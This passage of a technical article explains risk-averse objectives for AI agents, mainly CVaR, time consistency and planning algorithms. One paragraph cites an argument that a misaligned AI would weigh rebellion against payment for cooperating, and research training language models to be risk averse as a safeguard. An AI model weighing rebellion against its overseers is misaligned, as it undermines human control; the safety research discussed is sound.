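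The argument from repetition also depends on failures being independent. It fails in the earlier example, where there is a 10 per cent chance that A crashes half the time and a 90 per cent chance that it never crashes. The average over 1,000 episodes then has a CVaR of about −20, no better than a single run. Copies of one program on a thousand machines share their faults, so running a large fleet may reduce risk much less than its size suggests.

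Ruin is another exception. If a crash destroys the robot, no later episodes can make up for it. Under A, the robot then lasts 20 episodes on average and earns about 140 in total, while under B it earns 5,000 over a thousand episodes. Expected value also favours B, as long as the designer calculates it over the robot's whole life and not one episode at a time.

Expected value does worse when gains and losses compound. A bet that multiplies the bettor's entire wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, has an expected gain of 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, mean wealth has grown about 130-fold because of a few enormous winners, but the median bettor has about half of one per cent of their starting wealth left. Expected utility can handle this case, since an agent with logarithmic utility refuses the bet, but an agent that maximises expected money accepts it every time.

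Some losses should not be added to a common total. If a crash kills someone, the proceeds of other runs go to other people and do not help the victim. Rigter describes an aggressive medical treatment that is best for most patients but harms a minority. A hospital can average outcomes over thousands of patients, but each patient is treated only once. Rigter suggests that it might be better to let each patient choose.

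### Putting the caution into the weights

The main rivals to expected utility keep most of its structure but change how probabilities are used to weight outcomes. In John Quiggin's 1982 theory of rank-dependent utility, an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. In *Expected utility*, Quiggin (2002) treats John Rawls's maximin rule, which ranks options only by their worst possible outcome, as an extreme form of such weighting.

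Menahem Yaari's dual theory (1987) keeps utility linear in money and represents caution only through the weights. CVaR belongs to the same family, as Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*. Yaari replaced the independence axiom, which concerns mixing probabilities, with one about blending payoffs. If X is better than Y, then half of X plus half of Z must be at least as good as half of Y plus half of Z, provided that Z rises and falls with both. CVaR satisfies this version of independence, so a defender can ask why the version about mixing probabilities should have priority.

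The philosopher Lara Buchak offers an answer to that question in a theory of what people ought to do. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU(X) = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

Here x₁ is the worst outcome and the sum runs over the better ones in order. With r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100. Its expected value is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, but with r(p) = p² it scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the agent declines the bet. With linear utility, r(p) = p² gives the "worse of two runs" measure, which ranks A below B. CVaR corresponds to linear utility and an r that stays at zero until p reaches 1 − α, then rises linearly to 1.

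Buchak argues that two people can agree on how good and how likely every outcome is and still reasonably disagree about strategy. One may think that securing something moderately good is the better way to get what they want, while the other would rather have a chance of something very good. Once the utilities are fixed, expected utility theory allows only one way of making that trade.

The best-known evidence that people don't always maximise expected utility comes from Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Expected utility cannot produce both preferences with any utility function for money, because the two choices differ only in an 89 per cent chance that both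 options share, which yields $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

With utility linear in money, CVaR at α = 0.1 matches only one of the two typical preferences. It favours the sure million, which has a CVaR of 1 million against 0.9 million for the lottery. In the other choice, the worst 10 per cent of outcomes are all zero for both options, so they tie. Giving some weight to the mean breaks the tie in favour of the option most people choose, and the combined criterion matches both preferences if CVaR keeps about 80 per cent or more of the weight.

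Risk-averse choices are common, but that doesn't make them rational. In one set of laboratory experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56 and 81 per cent of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition. A defender of expected utility can accept these figures and still regard the choices as mistakes.

Majumdar and Pavone object on more practical grounds. They describe adjusting the costs until the robot seems cautious enough as "cost function hacking", and warn that careless adjustments can make the robot behave irrationally. They also doubt that passengers would accept a self-driving car on the assurance that, on average, it does not crash.

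This is a fair description of much engineering practice, but CVaR removes less of the guesswork than it seems to. The score of −20 for A depends on the −50 that someone assigned to a crash, and α is another number to choose. But α has the same meaning in every application, so a regulator can more easily require that a robot do well in its worst 5 per cent of runs than check whether −590 is the right penalty for a collision.

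### Concave utility and distorted probabilities

Expected utility can produce caution through a concave utility function, under which each extra unit of reward matters less than the one before. Distortion measures, including CVaR, leave the rewards unchanged and give more weight to the worst-ranked outcomes. The two kinds of caution can lead to the same choice between A and B but to different choices when the stakes change.

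The economist Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 that concave utility cannot sensibly explain caution over small sums. If an agent with exponential utility turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, its utility must curve so sharply that it would also turn down an even chance of losing $770 or winning any amount. An agent that rejects the small bet under a distortion measure would accept a bet of any size if the gain were somewhat larger relative to the loss. Föllmer and Weber object to this indifference to scale.

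Bounded utility also has an advantage for safety. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that a misaligned but sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept a modest payment to cooperate with humans instead of gambling on rebellion. Based on this argument, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, train language models towards the exponential utility u(x) = −exp(−γx), with γ = 0.01 per dollar. An agent with this utility values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38.

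CVaR would give weaker protection in some of these cases. Take a gamble that pays nothing with probability 0.05 and otherwise pays a prize. Under the exponential utility above, it is never worth more than about $300, however large the prize. Under CVaR at α = 0.1, it is worth half the prize, so a large enough prize makes it worth more than any given payment. An agent that follows CVaR disregards the size of the prize only when the chance of failure is at least α, in which case it values the gamble at nothing.

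### Mixing the mean with CVaR

A designer doesn't have to choose between the mean and the tail. A common compromise, which Brazil uses in dispatching its power plants, takes a weighted average of the two:

M(X) = (1 − λ) · E[X] + λ · CVaR(X; α)

The weight λ runs from 0 (the mean alone) to 1 (CVaR alone). The mixture is again a distortion measure, with distortion function g(u) = (1 − λ)u + λ min(u/α, 1). Because g is concave, the mixture is coherent.

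At α = 0.1, A scores 7(1 − λ) − 20λ = 7 − 27λ, while B scores 5. The designer switches from A to B at λ = 2/27, or about 0.074. A small weight on the tail is enough because A's mean is only 2 points higher than B's, while its CVaR is 25 points lower. The switching point also depends on α. It is λ = 2/57 when α = 0.05 and λ = 2/7 when α = 0.3. Readers can therefore tell little about how cautious the system is from λ alone.

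The mixture corrects the worst of CVaR's insensitivity to outcomes above the tail. With λ = 0.5, the policy that crashes in 10 per cent of runs scores −23 and the one that crashes in 90 per cent scores −47. The mixture still violates independence. In the earlier example with α = 0.5, the sure −60 scores higher than the gamble for every λ above 0.2, but once each is mixed with a sure 100, the gamble scores higher at every λ.

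Two sets of axioms single out this mixture of CVaR and the mean. Han and colleagues start from "concentration aversion". This requires that, for some stress event, a pair of losses with fixed individual distributions never be rated safer when both have their worst cases in that event than when they do not. They prove that a law-invariant risk measure with this property can depend only on CVaR and the mean. If the measure is also coherent, it must be a weighted average of the two.

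Blier-Wong and colleagues derive the same mixtures from a fairness argument. In it, two institutions toss a coin to decide which of two losses each will bear, which exposes both to the risk of getting the worse one. The central axiom requires that the institutions can cancel this extra risk with a side payment that is agreed in advance and depends on the toss. An average of CVaRs at two different levels violates this axiom, because each level requires a different payment. Neither set of axioms determines λ.

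### The best mean among the safest policies

A designer who won't give up any tail performance can use the mean as a tie-breaker. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) show in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* that several policies may share the best possible CVaR, and they look for the one with the best mean. They criticise weighted mixtures of the two because a better mean can make up for a worse tail.

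In an example from Rigter and colleagues, the agent has a 0.1 probability of reaching a state where it incurs a cost of 10 and a 0.9 probability of reaching a state where it can choose between actions. The best achievable CVaR at α = 0.1 is a cost of 10, and any action in the second state that keeps the total cost at 10 or below leaves it unchanged. An earlier algorithm chooses the action with the lowest worst-case cost, because its imaginary adversary assigns no probability to that state and the algorithm then defaults to extreme caution. Rigter and colleagues instead choose the action with the lowest average cost among those that can never push the total above 10. They exclude a third action, which might bring the total to 20, because it would raise the CVaR.

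In general, their agent follows a CVaR-optimal policy until it reaches a history to which the adversary assigns zero probability. From then on it maximises the mean, using only actions that guarantee a total cost no higher than the VaR. They prove that such a continuation always exists and that switching to it preserves the CVaR.

They tested the method over 20,000 simulated episodes in each of four problems. In one, a shop orders stock under uncertain demand. In another, a car crosses Los Angeles, with journey times based on real traffic data and some added rare jams. The results at α = 0.02 were:

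| Method | Mean profit | Profit in worst 2% | Mean journey (minutes) | Slowest 2% (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 164 | −16 | 120 | 316 |
| CVaR, earlier algorithm | 114 | 14 | 167 | 210 |
| CVaR, then mean | 150 | 13 | 164 | 211 |

In the shop, the tie-breaker recovers about 70 per cent of the average profit that the earlier algorithm gave up, with almost no change in the tail. On the road, it recovers only 3 of the 47 minutes that caution adds to the average journey, so most of the delay is a real trade-off that no tie-breaker can avoid. The cautious car takes 44 minutes longer on average to save 105 minutes on the slowest journeys. Under a weighted mixture, this is worthwhile only if λ is above about 0.3. Giving CVaR strict priority means accepting any increase in the average journey time, even to save a single minute in the tail.

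### Whose attitude to risk

In a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues ask who should decide the attitude to risk of an AI agent that acts on someone's behalf. They take three possible answers from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. The agent might defer to its user's attitude, adopt one that an outside standard requires, or use any attitude within reasonable limits. Deference makes most sense for an agent that represents its user, for example by writing the user's emails. An agent used as a tool for getting results can follow a risk profile set by its developer, much as a pension provider offers a few funds with different levels of risk.

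When the user's attitude is unknown, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that missing a good outcome is a harm too. An over-cautious financial adviser costs clients money they would have liked to earn, and anyone who treats that as less serious than a loss of the same size is already assuming risk aversion.

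They lean towards the tool model, with a menu of agents and limits set by the developer. One reason is that people's choices between hypothetical lotteries change with the stakes, the probabilities and the context, so a model fitted to those choices may not predict what the user will accept. Asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 is cruder but more reliable. In their example, the most cautious users get an agent that takes them to the airport six hours before an international flight, and the most adventurous get one that takes them there an hour before.

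A user's attitude to risk cannot settle how much risk to impose on other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who hates being late, and whose self-driving car, designed to avoid only lateness, therefore travels 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. If the return measured only lateness, a smaller α would make the problem worse, because the tail would contain only late arrivals, not collisions.

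## Risk of the whole episode or risk at every step: results on time consistency

An agent that maximises CVaR can make a plan at the start of an episode and want to drop it halfway through, because CVaR violates independence. How much this matters depends on how the designer applies CVaR to a sequence of decisions. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, compare three ways of doing so. Leaving out discounting, write R₀, R₁, …, R_T for the rewards of an episode:

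- Static CVaR, which they call "precommitted", applies CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode: CVaR(R₀ + … + R_T; α). The agent then sticks to the plan that scores best.
- Nested CVaR works backwards from the last step. The value at step t is V_t = CVaR(R_t + V_{t+1}; α), given the state at step t, so CVaR applies to values that are themselves CVaRs.
- Fixed CVaR starts afresh at every step. The agent looks at all the rewards still to come, computes CVaR(R_t + … + R_T; α) given the present state, and picks the action with the highest result.

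Fixed CVaR came from distributional reinforcement learning, in which agents learn the whole distribution of returns, not just the mean. It is the easiest of the three to add to such an agent.

### A plan the agent abandons

Adding an initial coin flip turns the earlier mixture example into a two-stage problem. Heads gives 100 and ends the episode. After tails, the agent chooses between a sure −60 and a second flip that gives −100 or 0. At α = 0.5, as before, planning to gamble has a CVaR of −50 and planning to take the sure loss has a CVaR of −60, so the agent plans to gamble.

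If it re-applies α = 0.5 after tails, the gamble scores −100 and the agent takes the sure −60 instead.

Changing its mind can leave the agent worse off by its own original standard. Suppose it could also have walked away before the first flip for a sure −55:

| Method | At the start | After tails | Static CVaR of what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | plays | gambles | −50 |
| Fixed | plays | takes −60 | −60 |
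| Nested | walks away | – | −55 |

The fixed agent plays because it expects to gamble later, but then it changes its mind and ends up with a result it would have turned down at the start. An agent that foresaw this change would decline to play. The nested agent also declines, valuing both the position after tails and the whole game at −60.

A static agent can keep to its plan by adjusting α after each outcome. In the dual representation, the adversary doubles the probability of tails, which makes tails certain. The agent multiplies α by the same factor, so α rises from 0.5 to 1 after tails. The agent then compares the two options by their means and chooses the gamble, which averages −50. In a similar example from Gagne and Dayan, α rises from 0.1 to 1 by the second decision.

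### What consistency requires

Time consistency means that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best later. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call this a rather vague principle because it does not specify which criterion to use at the later stages. For example, the static agent is consistent if it judges the position after tails with α = 1, but inconsistent if it uses α = 0.5.

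One way to narrow the choice is to require that decisions not depend on states that can no longer happen, as *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multistage stochastic programming* (2009) proposes. Static CVaR fails this test because the agent's choice after tails depends on the payoff it would have received after heads. If the payoff after heads is −80 instead of 100, the plan to gamble after tails has a CVaR of −90 and the plan to take the sure −60 has a CVaR of −80, so the agent now plans to take the sure loss.

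Andrzej Ruszczyński's definition of time consistency, which Coache and Jaimungal (2022) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, concerns how a risk measure scores streams of rewards. If two streams are identical up to some later step, and one is sure to score at least as well from that step on, it must also score at least as well now. Nested CVaR meets this condition because its value at each step depends on the future only through the value at the next step.

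A nested score can still leave some later choices undetermined. In the example, heads falls outside the worst half, so a plan that throws away 50 of the 100 after heads has the same nested value at the start as one that keeps all 100. Shapiro and Li mention this problem, which arises whenever some improvements leave the one-step measure unchanged. Working backwards and choosing the best action in every state avoids it.

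### The price of nesting

Suppose a system loses 100 only if ten fair coin flips all come up tails, a probability of 1 in 1,024. The expected loss is about 0.1. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 doubles the weight of the worst half of outcomes, which gives a loss of about 0.2.

Nested CVaR works backward from the last flip. If the first nine flips have gone badly, the worst half of the possible outcomes is a loss of 100, so the value at that point is −100. One flip earlier, the worst half is again the bad side of the coin, which now has a value of −100. Repeating this step back to the start gives a score of −100, the same as for a certain loss of 100.

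The result is very sensitive to α. At each flip, nested CVaR gives the bad side a weight of 0.5/α, up to a maximum of 1, and the ten weights multiply:

| α | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | −0.12 | −0.91 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −16 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −100 |

A designer could correct for this with a milder α at each step, but the right α depends on the risk. Setting α to 0.933, the tenth root of 0.5, reproduces the static score of −0.2. If another part of the system can lose 100 on a single flip, however, static CVaR at 0.5 gives −100, while nested CVaR at 0.933 gives about −54.

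Gagne and Dayan built an example in which this changes the decision. At α = 0.1, their nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a route whose worst outcome is a loss of 5. Even partway along that route, the probability of losing 5 is only 0.001. That loss occurs only after several unlikely transitions, each of which fills the worst tenth of outcomes at its own step.

Adding steps can lower the nested CVaR even when every step is favourable on average. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan consider a chain of states that each pay +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, each step has a CVaR of −1, so ten steps have a nested CVaR of −10. The static CVaR of the same ten steps is about +4.3, because ten losses in a row almost never happen. For any α below 0.2, lengthening the chain lowers the nested value. Making a robot decide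 ten times a second instead of once could therefore make it far more cautious, even with α unchanged.

Nested CVaR is not always more cautious than static CVaR, though. Suppose a coin flip leads to a sure loss of 20 on heads, and on tails to a loss of 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to no loss. At α = 0.5 both branches have a CVaR of −20, so the nested value is −20. Static CVaR averages over the worst half of all runs, which includes every loss of 100 and most of the losses of 20, so it is lower, at −28.

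### Why CVaR cannot have both properties

Using the mean doesn't require a choice between evaluating the whole episode and evaluating each step. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) points out that expectations can be iterated, meaning that the expected value of tomorrow's expected values is today's expected value. Ideally, a risk measure would also give the same score whether it was applied to the whole episode or step by step.

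Among law-invariant coherent risk measures, only the mean and the worst case are time consistent. This result, which Shapiro and Li restate, rules out CVaR at every α strictly between 0 and 1 and every mixture of the mean and CVaR that gives weight to both.

Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved a more general theorem in 2009 that does not assume coherence. It shows that a risk measure must belong to the entropic family, which includes the mean and the worst case as limits, if it is time consistent, depends at the start only on the distribution of the final outcome, and counts any possible loss as worse than none. The original proof used an infinite horizon. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves that two periods are enough if each brings fresh randomness, so the theorem also applies to short episodes.

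Entropic risk is time-consistent because its logarithm and exponential cancel when the result of one step is used in the next, leaving an ordinary expectation of exp(−γX). With γ = 0.05, the ten flips score −2.7 whether the risk is calculated flip by flip or all at once. However, entropic risk is not coherent, because its penalty for uncertainty grows faster than the stakes.

The agent must also keep its risk aversion, γ, constant. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that entropic risk is time consistent under this condition. But with discounting, a reward t steps from the start is scaled down by the discount factor to the power t, which has the same effect on the agent's initial plan as scaling down γ. If the agent applies the full γ to the remaining rewards when it reaches that step, it is more cautious than it had planned to be.

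Beiglböck and colleagues attribute the difficulty to ordinary law invariance, which requires the same score for two risks with the same final distribution, even if news about them arrives at different times. They replace it with "adapted" law invariance, which lets the score also depend on how information arrives. The coherent, time-consistent measures that satisfy this weaker condition and a mild continuity requirement are nested. Each step takes the lowest value over a set of mixtures of CVaRs, so nested CVaR qualifies.

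In the ten-flip example, the weaker condition permits a large difference. If a computer makes all ten flips at once and announces only whether the loss occurred, nested CVaR at α = 0.5 is −0.2. If it announces the flips one by one, the value is −100, even though the agent can do nothing between flips. Timing clearly matters when early news lets an agent change course, but it is hard to see why a designer should rate the same gamble 500 times worse because the results arrive gradually.

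### A later criterion fitted to the plan

In November 2026, Shapiro and Li started with a policy, such as one that is optimal for static CVaR, and constructed conditional risk measures under which that policy is time consistent.

The main assumption is that no rival policy is uniformly better. In every state, and for every rival, the given policy's immediate cost must be no higher than the rival's in some event of positive probability. The constructed measure uses only such events to calculate costs in excess of the given policy's cost, and takes the highest result over all rivals. The given policy then scores exactly zero at every stage and no rival can score below zero, so the given policy stays optimal throughout.

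This result shows that a static-CVaR plan that meets the assumption need not be inconsistent in itself, because some set of later criteria supports it at every stage. But the construction gives no reason to adopt those criteria. A policy that costs 100 in 99 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest also meets the assumption when compared with one that always costs 1, because its cost is lower in the remaining 1 per cent. Shapiro and Li state that their measures depend on the given policy and are not law invariant. The result therefore cannot help a designer choose between policies, and it does not affect the impossibility theorem.

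### Nesting or commitment

The practical case for nesting rests on Ruszczyński's work. In *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), he introduced Markov risk measures. *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explains that these score the next transition by a rule that depends on the current state and not on the history. With CVaR as the one-step measure and discount factor γ, the best value of a state s satisfies

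V(s) = max over actions a of CVaR(r + γV(s′); α)

where r is the reward and s′ the next state after action a. This is the standard planning equation with CVaR in place of the mean. Ruszczyński derived equations of this type for finite horizons and for discounted infinite ones, and proved that a version of policy iteration, a standard planning method, converges in the infinite case. The agent needs no memory of past rewards or of an adjusted α.

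Nesting can also be interpreted in terms of model error. Coache and Jaimungal note that optimising a nested coherent measure amounts to optimising a worst-case expectation. For nested CVaR, an adversary may multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α at every step. Over ten steps at α = 0.5, the probability of a trajectory can therefore grow by a factor of up to 1,024, whereas static CVaR limits the factor to 2 for the whole episode. The nested version suits a designer who suspects that every transition in the model may be wrong in the worst direction, but it seems much too harsh for one who trusts the model and dislikes bad luck.

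*Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) cites earlier authors who argue that nested risk measures are hard to elicit, interpret and justify, and that they can be overly conservative. A regulator can understand "the average of the worst 5 per cent of journeys", but few people could say what the CVaR of a CVaR of a CVaR measures, or what value of it would be acceptable. The same authors favour committing to a policy chosen at the start, because this fits how people judge whether a final outcome is acceptable.

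Commitment has an awkward consequence for safety, which Gagne and Dayan demonstrate in a simulated grid. The agent starts at the top left. Leaving on the right pays 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling off the bottom into lava costs 15. Any move may slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. At α = 0.18 the three agents behave as follows:

- The nested agent quits at once.
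- The fixed agent sets out for the goal but turns back to quit if it slips to a lower row.
- The static agent keeps heading for the goal from every square, even in the row next to the lava.

The static agent would have quit if it had started in the bottom row with α = 0.18. When it slips there instead, it is already in the bad tail of its original plan, so its adjusted α is higher and it takes more risk. Good luck lowers α and makes the agent more cautious. In Gagne and Dayan's second paper, an agent faces a 5 per cent chance of termination at each step, and its α falls from 0.3 to 0.26 and then to 0.22 as it survives.

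This is right by the standard of the whole episode, since quitting from the bottom row would lower the static CVaR. Anyone standing near the robot at that moment may disagree, because the robot is least cautious when things have already gone wrong, and the successful runs that justified the plan will not help them.

A program can keep to a commitment more easily than a person can, because it only has to store the adjusted α with the rest of its state. But the commitment is easy to break by accident. If an operator restarts the planner halfway through an episode with the original α, or the software replans from scratch at every step, the objective changes from static CVaR to fixed CVaR.

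### Risk in people and animals

The neuroscientists Gagne and Dayan compared the variants to model behaviour. They reanalysed choices that 792 people made in the "two-step task". In each of 200 trials, a participant picks one of two options, which leads to one of two further pairs of options with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. The participant then picks from that pair and either wins or does not, with chances that drift over time.

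A model with CVaR fitted slightly better on average than one based on the mean, after a penalty for its extra parameters, but it was the better model for only 40 per cent of participants. Many of these participants had an estimated α below 0.2. Without CVaR in the model, their caution looked like slow learning or a habit of repeating the last choice. The fitted α reflects ignorance of the winning chances as well as luck, so it does not measure attitude to chance alone.

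The data cannot show which variant people use, because all three gave equivalent results on this task. Gagne and Dayan suggest that discounting could help to tell them apart. Suppose a reward lies at the end of a chain that has a 5 per cent chance of terminating at each step. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR treats each 5 per cent chance as 50 per cent, so the reward loses half its value with every additional step. Fixed CVaR discounts steeply at first and then more gently, which resembles hyperbolic discounting, a pattern psychologists have long linked to broken resolutions.

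Gagne and Dayan also suggest that some extreme caution may come from seeing a problem as a long series of separate dangers. If so, encouraging people to consider the whole course of events should make them less cautious. The link to animals is looser. They argue that a focus on the worst outcomes suits animals whose survival is often at risk, but they did not test any.

### Tasks without an end

Some systems, such as a power grid or a factory, run indefinitely, so they have no episode return to which CVaR could be applied. Discounting makes the return finite, but it gives almost no weight to the distant future. Even with a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 6,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.002.

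Long-run CVaR instead measures the risk of a single period's cost after the system has settled into a steady state. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) minimise this CVaR, which is the average of the worst α fraction of costs. In terms of rewards, the maximisation formula means that, for any fixed η, the agent maximises the long-run average of η − (η − R)⁺/α, where R is the reward of one period. This is an ordinary average-reward MDP, in which some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. Learning is difficult because the right η is the VaR of the current policy, which changes as the policy does. Wang and colleagues therefore update the VaR estimate, the action values and the policy together from a single stream of experience.

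They point out that their criterion cannot distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. If each failed hour costs the same, a grid that fails for one hour in every thousand has the same long-run CVaR as one that fails for ten hours in a row once every ten thousand hours. Only the second grid is dangerous for a hospital with eight hours of backup power.

*Ergodic Risk Measures* places such criteria in a wider class, meant for agents that never stop learning. The agent must be able to compute its risk from a finite stretch of recent experience, and it may revise its rankings as the world changes. The paper argues that static and nested measures both fail here. It reasonably objects that a static measure would need either unlimited memory or a cut-off after which nothing counts. It also argues that nested measures fail because time consistency prevents new observations from changing how risky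 one option is relative to another. This seems too strong, because a nested value depends on the current state and so responds to what the agent observes. It does not respond to a change in the model or in α, but the agent could recompute it after such a change.

In one of the paper's experiments, an agent chose repeatedly between two states. One gave a reward of about −0.7 every time, and the other gave about −1.0 or −0.2 with equal probability. With α at 0.9, the agent learned to prefer the variable state, which has the higher mean reward. When the experimenters lowered α to 0.1 after 50,000 steps, it learned to prefer the steady one.

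Both long-run criteria assume that the system settles into a steady state that does not depend on where it began. The usual way to ensure this is to assume the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a crash that destroys the robot. If the model includes such a crash as a permanent state, every policy that is sure to crash eventually gets the same long-run score, whether the robot lasts ten minutes or ten years.

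## Theorems and counterexamples on computing CVaR-optimal policies

The standard tool for maximising expected return is the Bellman recursion, which works backwards from the last step. The value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. This works because the rewards already collected do not affect which continuation has the highest mean. When maximising static CVaR, past rewards matter because they help determine whether the run ends up in the tail.

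Suppose a first coin flip costs the agent either 60 or nothing. Both results lead to the same state, where the agent can stop or take a second flip that pays 30 or −18, a mean of 6. At α = 0.75, the four possible plans score as follows:

| When the agent takes the second flip | Static CVaR |
|---|---|
| Never | −40 |
| Always | −42 |
| Only after losing 60 | −36 |
| Only after losing nothing | −46 |

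The worst three quarters of runs include every run that lost 60 and the worse half of the others. After a loss of 60, both results of the second flip count, so the agent flips because flipping has the higher mean. After losing nothing, only the bad result counts, so the agent stops. A policy that depends only on the current state must treat both cases the same way, and its best possible CVaR is −40, even if it chooses at random in that state.

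*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) gives an example where the principle behind the recursion, that the remainder of an optimal plan must itself be optimal, fails. The agent can either make a zero-cost move, which has a 50% chance of landing it in a trap with a cost of 1, or incur a cost of 0.5 to escape permanently. Over two steps at α = 0.5, one optimal plan is to make the zero-cost move and then, if the agent has avoided the trap, escape at a cost of 0.5. Escaping is pointless with only one step left, but its cost doesn't affect the CVaR because the trapped runs already fill the worst half of outcomes.

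### Adding the running reward to the state

Bäuerle and Ott's solution starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the maximum of η − E[(η − X)⁺]/α over thresholds η. The designer maximises over policies as well, and the two maximisations can be made in either order. The method therefore goes through the thresholds one at a time:

1. Fix a threshold η, which serves as a target for the return.
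2. Add the remaining target m to the state. It starts at η, and each reward r reduces it to m − r. With a discount factor γ, the new target is (m − r)/γ, which keeps it in the units of the next step's rewards.
3. Find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall at the end of the episode. This is an ordinary MDP on the enlarged state, so the Bellman recursion works.
4. Compute the score for this η, and repeat for other thresholds to find the best one.

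In the two-coin-flip example with η = 0, the target starts at 0 and rises to 60 after a loss of 60. Stopping then leaves a shortfall of 60, while flipping leaves 30 or 78, an average of 54, so the agent flips. If the agent lost nothing, the target is still 0. Stopping then leaves no shortfall, while flipping leaves 9 on average, so the agent stops. The expected shortfall is 27, and the score is 0 − 27/0.75 = −36, the best in the table above.

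| η | Expected shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0 | −60 |
| −30 | 12 | −46 |
| 0 | 27 | −36 |
| 30 | 54 | −42 |

The last step, the search over η, is one-dimensional but has to cover the whole range. Between η = 18 and η = 30, the best policy for the threshold is to flip every time, and the score stays at exactly −42. A search that starts there and only tries small changes will find no improvement and stop.

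Bäuerle and Ott prove that an optimal policy needs no information about the past beyond the current state and the remaining target. They also give conditions under which an optimal policy exists, and extend the method to infinite-horizon discounted problems. Once η is fixed, the agent maximises an ordinary expected utility, so it has no reason to abandon its plan halfway through. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) extends the state in the same way for static risk measures more generally, by adding the accumulated cost.

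The drawback is that the remaining target can be any real number, so a program has to round it to a grid. The range the grid must cover depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the episode.

### Tracking a risk level instead

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed adding a different number to the state, a risk level y between 0 and 1. They built on a decomposition of the dual representation that Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had proved, in which the adversary works in stages. It first multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′), and then it attacks what follows with whatever is left of its budget of 1/α:

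CVaR(X; α) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR(X given s′; αξ(s′))

The factors lie between 0 and 1/α and average to 1. In the coin-flip example with α = 0.75, if the plan is to flip again only after a loss, the adversary multiplies the probability of a loss by 4/3 and the probability of no loss by 2/3. After a loss, the risk level becomes 1 and the plan's average return is −54. Otherwise, the risk level becomes 0.5 and the return is 0. The total is 0.5 × 4/3 × (−54) = −36, as before.

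The decomposition applies to a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues turned it into a recursion for finding the best one by having the agent maximise at every step:

V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }

Chow and colleagues presented a theorem that their method's solution is the best achievable CVaR for every starting state and every α. A single computation would therefore work for users with any level of caution. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of the rewards, so the same grid of risk levels would work for any problem. They also bounded the error from interpolating between these levels and tested the method on path planning in a grid with thousands of states. Earlier methods had no comparable guarantee of getting close to the best policy in finite time.

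The recursion also gives the right answer, −36, for the two coin flips. Several groups extended the recursion or applied it, for example to motion planning for automated vehicles.

### The recursion that promises too much

In 2023 Hau and colleagues showed that the theorem is false. Their counterexample has one decision and uses α = 0.5. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it receives 10. In state 1 it can pass and receive 0, or gamble and receive −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

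The agent has only two deterministic policies. If it passes, half of all runs return 0 and the other half return 10, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half of runs consists of the 20 per cent that return −50 and another 30 per cent that return 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Randomising between the two policies cannot do better than passing, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

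The recursion gives 4. Let ζ be the probability that the adversary assigns to state 1. With α = 0.5, it can choose any ζ from 0 to 1, and the risk level in state 1 is also ζ. Passing is then worth 10(1 − ζ), all of it from state 2. Gambling is worth 10 − 60ζ for ζ up to 0.4, where the tail in state 1 contains only the loss of 50, and 90ζ − 50 for larger ζ.

| ζ | Value if the agent gambles | Value if the agent passes | Larger of the two |
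|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
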